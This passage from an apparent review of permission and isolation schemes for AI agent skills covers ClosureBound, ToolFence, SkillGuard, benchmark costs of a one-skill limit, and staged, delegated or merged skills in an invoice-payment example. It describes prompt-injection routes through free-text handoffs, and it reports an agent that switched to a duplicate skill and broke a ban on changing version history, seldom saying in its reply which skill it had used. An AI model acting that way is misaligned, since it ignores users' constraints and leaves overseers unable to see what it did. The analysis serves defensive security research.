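The second condition concerns what the agent would do, whichever tool it uses. ClosureBound translates each request into a standard description, with fields such as the recipient and the amount, so a payment through a browser or a shell command has to meet the same limits as one through the payment tool. If the runtime can't work out what a command would do, it refuses the command or runs it in a sandbox that limits what it can do.

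Zhu and Wang wrote 40 test cases, 32 of which should not go ahead under the existing permission. A simplified version that identified only the main skill allowed 26 of the 32. Another traced all the dependencies, but only when the skill loaded, and allowed 20. The full version allowed none and handled the 8 harmless cases correctly. They designed the cases to exercise particular checks and ran no language model, so the results show which check covers which problem, but not how often those problems would occur.

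Tracing every dependency of a real skill may be difficult. Zhu and Wang examined 549 skills published by Anthropic and OpenAI. Of the 526 with extra files, only 21 named every file in SKILL.md, and 67 of the 549 linked to files outside their own folders. None had a header field listing its dependencies. An outside service can also change its software without changing its address, and ClosureBound can't detect this unless the service provides trustworthy evidence of which version it is running.

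The other systems deal with only part of this problem. ToolFence can limit a permission's uses, so that a payment permission ends after one payment. It also stores the general form of permissions its reviewing model has approved, so that it can skip the review in later sessions. The specific values must still match each new request, but a form the model approved by mistake could last well beyond the task. In SkillGuard, a user who allows an action for the session also approves later actions of the same kind, within the same limits, without seeing them.

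### Who writes the policy, and what it costs

The four permission systems differ most in how much they leave to a model.

| System | Who writes the policy | What a model judges at run time | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFence | A model, from the user's request | Whether to add a missing permission | 1.63 times the running time; 1.3 to 4.3 percentage points fewer ordinary tasks completed with Qwen3-max |
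| SkillGuard | The skill's author (in the trial, the researchers) | What a shell command would do | 24.7% more tokens; task completion down from 87.1% to 80.6% |
| SkillScope | A model, which rewrites the skill in advance | Whether the request meets a condition | About 47,000 tokens per skill for the analysis and rewriting; no loss on 249 tasks |
| ClosureBound | A trusted issuer, from the user's task and company policy | Nothing | 0.12 milliseconds for a local check; a new approval after any relevant update |

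Using a model more often doesn't necessarily make a system safer. In the Llama experiment, Li and colleagues also had a model judge every tool call. This took 3.6 times as long as no defence, compared with 1.8 times for ToolFence, and let slightly more attacks through (7.0% against 5.1%). In their main timing test, CaMeL, which fixes its plan before reading untrusted data, took almost 13 times as long as an unprotected agent.

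SkillGuard reduced task completion only on Codex, which completed 40 of 41 tasks without it and 32 with it. The researchers think some manifests may have left out permissions the agent needed. Codex also tended to make a new plan after a refusal, and its average running time rose from 190 to 365 seconds. Claude Code usually stopped when SkillGuard refused an action, so its average running time fell from 338 to 193 seconds.

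The trial couldn't measure how often SkillGuard would interrupt the user, which may be its biggest drawback. The researchers also examined 1,260 public skills, and more than half of the permissions they classified were in the "dangerous" category, for which SkillGuard asks the user to decide. Li and colleagues note that people accept the vast majority of such prompts. If so, the trial's automatic approvals may be close to how real users would respond.

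ClosureBound would also need human attention, because even a harmless update to a helper skill invalidates the old permission. Zhu and Wang suggest letting a company approve a range of versions in advance, under a policy that limits what those versions may do. Their timings exclude network access, signature checks and finding the dependencies, so a real deployment would be slower.

An accounts office could avoid some of these drawbacks because its most dangerous action is easy to describe. It could write one fixed rule that allows a single payment per invoice, only to accounts on its supplier list and only up to a set amount. No model would have to judge anything at run time, and staff would need to update the rule only when a supplier changed its bank details. An attacker could still send a false invoice in a real supplier's name, but the money would go to that supplier.

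## Benchmarks of ordinary work and the cost of a one-skill limit

Limiting an agent to one skill makes some ordinary tasks harder, because they draw on several. In two benchmarks, about 70% of the tasks come with more than one skill, though this probably overstates how often real work needs them. Extra skills can also interfere with each other. When a task does need two, a developer can run them one after the other, give each to a separate agent, or merge them, but all three options reduce protection.

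### How many skills a task needs

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much skills help agents with 87 professional tasks, such as analysing financial filings or repairing software. Each of 18 combinations of model and runtime attempted every task three times with the task's own skills and three times without. On average, the skills raised the pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Of the 87 tasks, 64 come with at least two skills.

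| Skills attached to the task | Tasks | Pass rate without skills | Pass rate with skills | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 32.2% | 50.2% | 18.0 |
| 2 or 3 | 43 | 34.4% | 53.4% | 19.0 |
| 4 or more | 21 | 34.8% | 44.9% | 10.1 |

The researchers suggest that the gain is smaller with four or more skills because the extra skills add overhead or conflicting guidance. That may be right, but the three groups contain different tasks. The effect on individual tasks ranged from a loss of 7.4 points to a gain of 92.6, so a nine-point difference between groups of 43 and 21 tasks could easily be chance. Running the same tasks with fewer of their skills would be a better test.

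An attached skill isn't always a needed one. Agents passed about a third of the trials without any skills, and often ignored the skills they had. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 opened at least one of a task's skills in 178 of 261 trials, with a pass rate of 63.9%. In the other 83 trials, its pass rate works out at about 55%. (The agent may have skipped the skills mainly on tasks it found easy.)

The benchmark's designers also asked for tasks that use three to six skills together, and reviewers rejected tasks that agents could solve without guidance. Li, Mu and colleagues (2026) built a second benchmark, with 30 tasks, to test their system AgentSkillOS (*Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale*). Twenty of those tasks designate two to four skills and ten designate one, according to *Where Natural Language Ends in Agents* (Shu, He and colleagues, 2026), which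 reused them. The experts who wrote these tasks chose the skills first and then devised work to suit them. Neither benchmark is a sample of what people ask agents to do.

Usage data from deployed agents would be better evidence, but little exists, and it doesn't count skills. *VisionClaw* (2026) reports on a smart-glasses assistant that received 555 spoken requests from four users. The agent made no tool calls for 21% of the requests, one for 27%, two or three for 23%, and four or more for 29%. The 48% with at most one call could hardly have needed two skills, so about half is a reasonable upper limit on the share of these users' requests that needed more than one. The true share could be much lower, because one skill can make several tool calls, such as one to read an invoice and another to save a note.

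### How much a limit could cost

No published benchmark seems to measure the one-skill limit itself, by running the same tasks with and without it. SkillsBench does allow a rough estimate of the worst case. Suppose an agent limited to one skill gets the full benefit on the 23 tasks with one skill attached and no benefit at all on the other 64. Its average pass rate would be

$$33.9 + \frac{23 \times 18.0}{87} \approx 38.7\%,$$

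compared with 50.5% when it can use every attached skill. The limit would then cost about 12 percentage points.

The actual loss should be smaller, since one skill out of three will often provide some of the help. But it could be larger if the limit also removes tools. The agents in SkillsBench kept a command line whether or not they had skills, so an agent without a skill lost mainly advice and ready-made scripts. An agent that loses its payment tool can't make payments, even if it knows the procedure.

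*SkillFusion* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the limit. The researchers used one existing benchmark each for spreadsheets, web browsing and software repair, with five skills for each. One condition takes the best result from any single skill on each task. This amounts to a one-skill limit with a perfect choice of skill, which nobody could make in advance. It also favours the single skill, because the best of five attempts benefits from luck. Even so, a merged version of all five skills did better on the spreadsheet and web tasks, although the best single skill did better on software repair. The researchers measured only usefulness and did not test attacks.

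### When a second skill does the same job

Some second skills are worse than useless. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *One Skill Too Many*, estimate from public repositories that nearly one in four skills installed for Claude Code has another skill beside it that does the same job. They tested 312 such pairs on three Claude models. For each pair, every model got the same request under four conditions:

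- the installed skill, A, alone
- a similar skill, B, alone
- A and B together
- A with an unrelated skill

The researchers recorded whether the agent completed the task and whether it fulfilled A's core functions. Core functions are requirements, such as a team's report format or a ban on certain commands, that a competent model would not usually meet unless the skill specified them.

Adding B lowered the share of runs that used A by 19.9 percentage points, while adding the unrelated skill lowered it by 5.9 points. Task completion didn't fall, but the share of core functions required only by A that the agents fulfilled fell by 5.6 points. A smaller check on Codex found a similar drop in the use of A.

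In one example, a skill for saving a handoff note forbids the agent to change the project's version history. After the researchers added a similar skill, Claude Haiku 4.5 used the new skill instead and committed the work to the history. It completed the task with and without the added skill, so an ordinary benchmark would have missed the broken rule. The user would probably have missed it too, because only one of the 113 runs where B replaced A ended with a reply that named the skill the agent had used.

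Yan and colleagues then tried a fix close to single-skill activation, a hook that refused the agent's first attempt to read B and told it to use A. The hook continued to refuse B once the agent was using A. The model turned to A in 96% of 179 refusals. Compared with runs without the hook, the agents fulfilled 9.1 percentage points more of the core functions that only A requires, and task completion again didn't fall. An enforced limit can therefore improve ordinary work when the second skill duplicates the first. But neither skill in these tests depended on the other, and there was no attacker.

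Hiding a skill was less reliable than refusing it. If a user's personal skill has the same name as a project's skill, Claude Code removes the project's version from the list the model sees. Even without planted text directing them there, models still opened files from the hidden skill in 29.2% of such runs, and Opus 5 did so in 53.1%.

A log of loaded skills can overstate how many skills a task needs. In these results, Opus 5 used both A and B in 36.8% of runs when both were installed, although either alone could do the job.

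### Skills that agents overlook

An agent allowed to use several skills won't necessarily use all the relevant ones. In the SKILDER test that required two roles, for example, one model never loaded both. If such omissions are common, a one-skill limit removes less capability than it seems to.

Lee and colleagues plan to measure this in *Skill Roulette*, but have no results yet. They will put four tasks, each with its own matching skill, into a single prompt and compare how often agents load each skill there with how often they load it when its task is given alone. Each combination of model and runtime will get 40 of these trials, in four task orders so that no task always comes last.

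To show why omissions matter, the researchers give a hypothetical example in which an agent loads each relevant skill with probability 0.6, independently of the others. It would load all four in only

$$0.6^4 \approx 13\%$$

of trials. For two skills, the figure would be 36%. If the measured rates turn out to be anywhere near this, an office might get better work by making separate requests and naming the skill in each, which is what the stricter form of the limit requires anyway.

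### Running one skill after another

Suppose the clerk asks the agent to summarise an invoice and pay it. The runtime could handle this as two stages:

1. Before the agent reads the invoice, the runtime fixes the order of the skills as invoice-summary, then payment.
2. Under invoice-summary, the agent reads the invoice and fills in a form with the amount, the due date and a supplier from the company's list.
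3. The runtime withdraws that skill's tools and starts the payment skill in a fresh context, which contains the clerk's request and the form but not the invoice.

A model could choose the order in step 1. In *Generative Skill Composition for LLM Agents*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, SkillComposer, to predict which skills a task needs and in what order, using the request, a description of the working environment, and the skills' names and descriptions. Asked which river-monitoring stations in Michigan recorded flooding during a certain week, SkillComposer picks three of 196 skills, which look up flood thresholds, download water levels, and compare the two. On SkillsBench, its choices raised the pass rate by 23.1 percentage points with GPT-5.2-Codex and 18.2 with Gemini 3 Pro, compared with no skills. SkillComposer loads all the chosen skills together, so a developer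 would have to separate the stages.

The payment stage doesn't receive anything that the handoff form has no field for, such as a discount for early payment or a note on the invoice that half the goods will arrive later. A free-text field would solve this, but an attacker could put instructions in it.

This arrangement drops the stricter rule of one skill per task, so a single request from the clerk can now take the agent from reading an outside document to making a payment. The form still limits the attacker to falsifying its three values.

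Some evidence suggests that running skills in stages doesn't harm ordinary work. AgentSkillOS, by Li, Mu and colleagues, divides a task into steps, assigns a skill to each, and tells later steps which files the earlier ones produced. A judging model clearly preferred its results to those of Claude Code, which had the same skills but could use them without restriction. However, AgentSkillOS used the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 to plan the steps, while Claude Code ran on Sonnet 4.5 throughout. The preferred version also added stages for preparation and refinement, so the better results may have come from the planning and extra stages rather than from separating the skills.

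Shu and colleagues made a fairer comparison, using the 20 tasks that designate several skills. Every condition used the same skills and the same plan, fixed in advance. In one condition, a single agent received the plan as written instructions. In another, called MetaSkill, the runtime started each skill in a fresh context and passed on selected text from earlier steps, up to 6,000 characters per step. With GLM-5.2, the judge preferred MetaSkill's result in 23 of 60 comparisons and the single agent's in 15, with 22 ties. Counting each tie as half a win, MetaSkill's share was 57%, with a 95% interval from 43% to 69%. The fresh contexts may not have improved the work, but they probably did not make it much worse.

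MetaSkill's handoff would do little to stop an attacker, though, because a malicious instruction fits easily into 6,000 characters and all the steps share one folder of files. Nobody seems to have tested how many ordinary tasks would still succeed with a handoff as narrow as the three-field form.

### Giving each skill its own agent

A coordinating agent could instead take the clerk's request, send the invoice to an agent that has only invoice-summary, and then ask a second agent to pay. Each of these two agents has only its own skill's tools. The main advantage over a fixed sequence is that the coordinator can choose the next step based on the previous result, such as skipping the payment if the document is a credit note.

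Some developers already divide work among agents in this way. *Codified Context* (2026) gives the logs of one software project, which cover 283 sessions over 70 days and 1,197 calls to separate agents, or about four per session. Of the 757 calls that could be classified, 57% went to specialists defined for the project, most often to review code or design network protocols. The logs show that this arrangement is practical for one project, but they include no comparison with a single agent doing the same work.

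Delegation takes extra model calls, and each specialist has only the information it gets from the coordinator and from shared files. In the SKILDER test with two roles, specialist agents completed somewhat fewer requests than one agent with every tool.

Each specialist has one skill, but the coordinator can reach both, so the system as a whole is no longer limited to one. As with a forked skill in Claude Code, a free-text summary can carry the attacker's instruction back to the coordinator. A developer could prevent this by requiring a form instead of free text and allowing the payment agent to start only if the clerk's request called for a payment. But these restrictions make the coordinator much less flexible, so the system starts to resemble the fixed sequence.

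### Merging the skills

The third option is a single skill for both reading and paying invoices. Only one skill is ever active, and the agent keeps all the details it has read without having to pass them through a form.

In the spreadsheet benchmark that Huang and colleagues used, simply joining the text of five skills gave worse results than using no skill at all. Their system, SkillFusion, has a model list each skill's instructions and the circumstances in which they apply, then looks for instructions that conflict or repeat each other. When two conflict, the merged skill states when to follow each one, or which takes priority. This raised success by 3.8 to 4.8 percentage points over a simpler method in which a model merged the skills, criticised the result and revised it.

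The system can miss conflicts. In a human audit, a strict version of its filter overlooked 24 incompatible pairs of instructions, and the final version caught only 14 of them. The system could also resolve a conflict the wrong way, for example by ranking a rule about paying quickly above one about checking with the supplier. A person should therefore review any merged skill that can move money. An office could do this for a few common combinations but not for all of them, since 30 skills make 435 possible pairs.

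Merging removes the most protection of the three options. It produces the large accounts skill described earlier, in which the limit no longer separates reading from paying. The office would have to rely on finer permissions, such as the supplier-list rule.

Merging makes more sense for skills that carry similar risks. The three flood skills read public data, and the task only produces a file of results. Combining them would save the agent two handoffs and give an attacker little more than any one of them already does.
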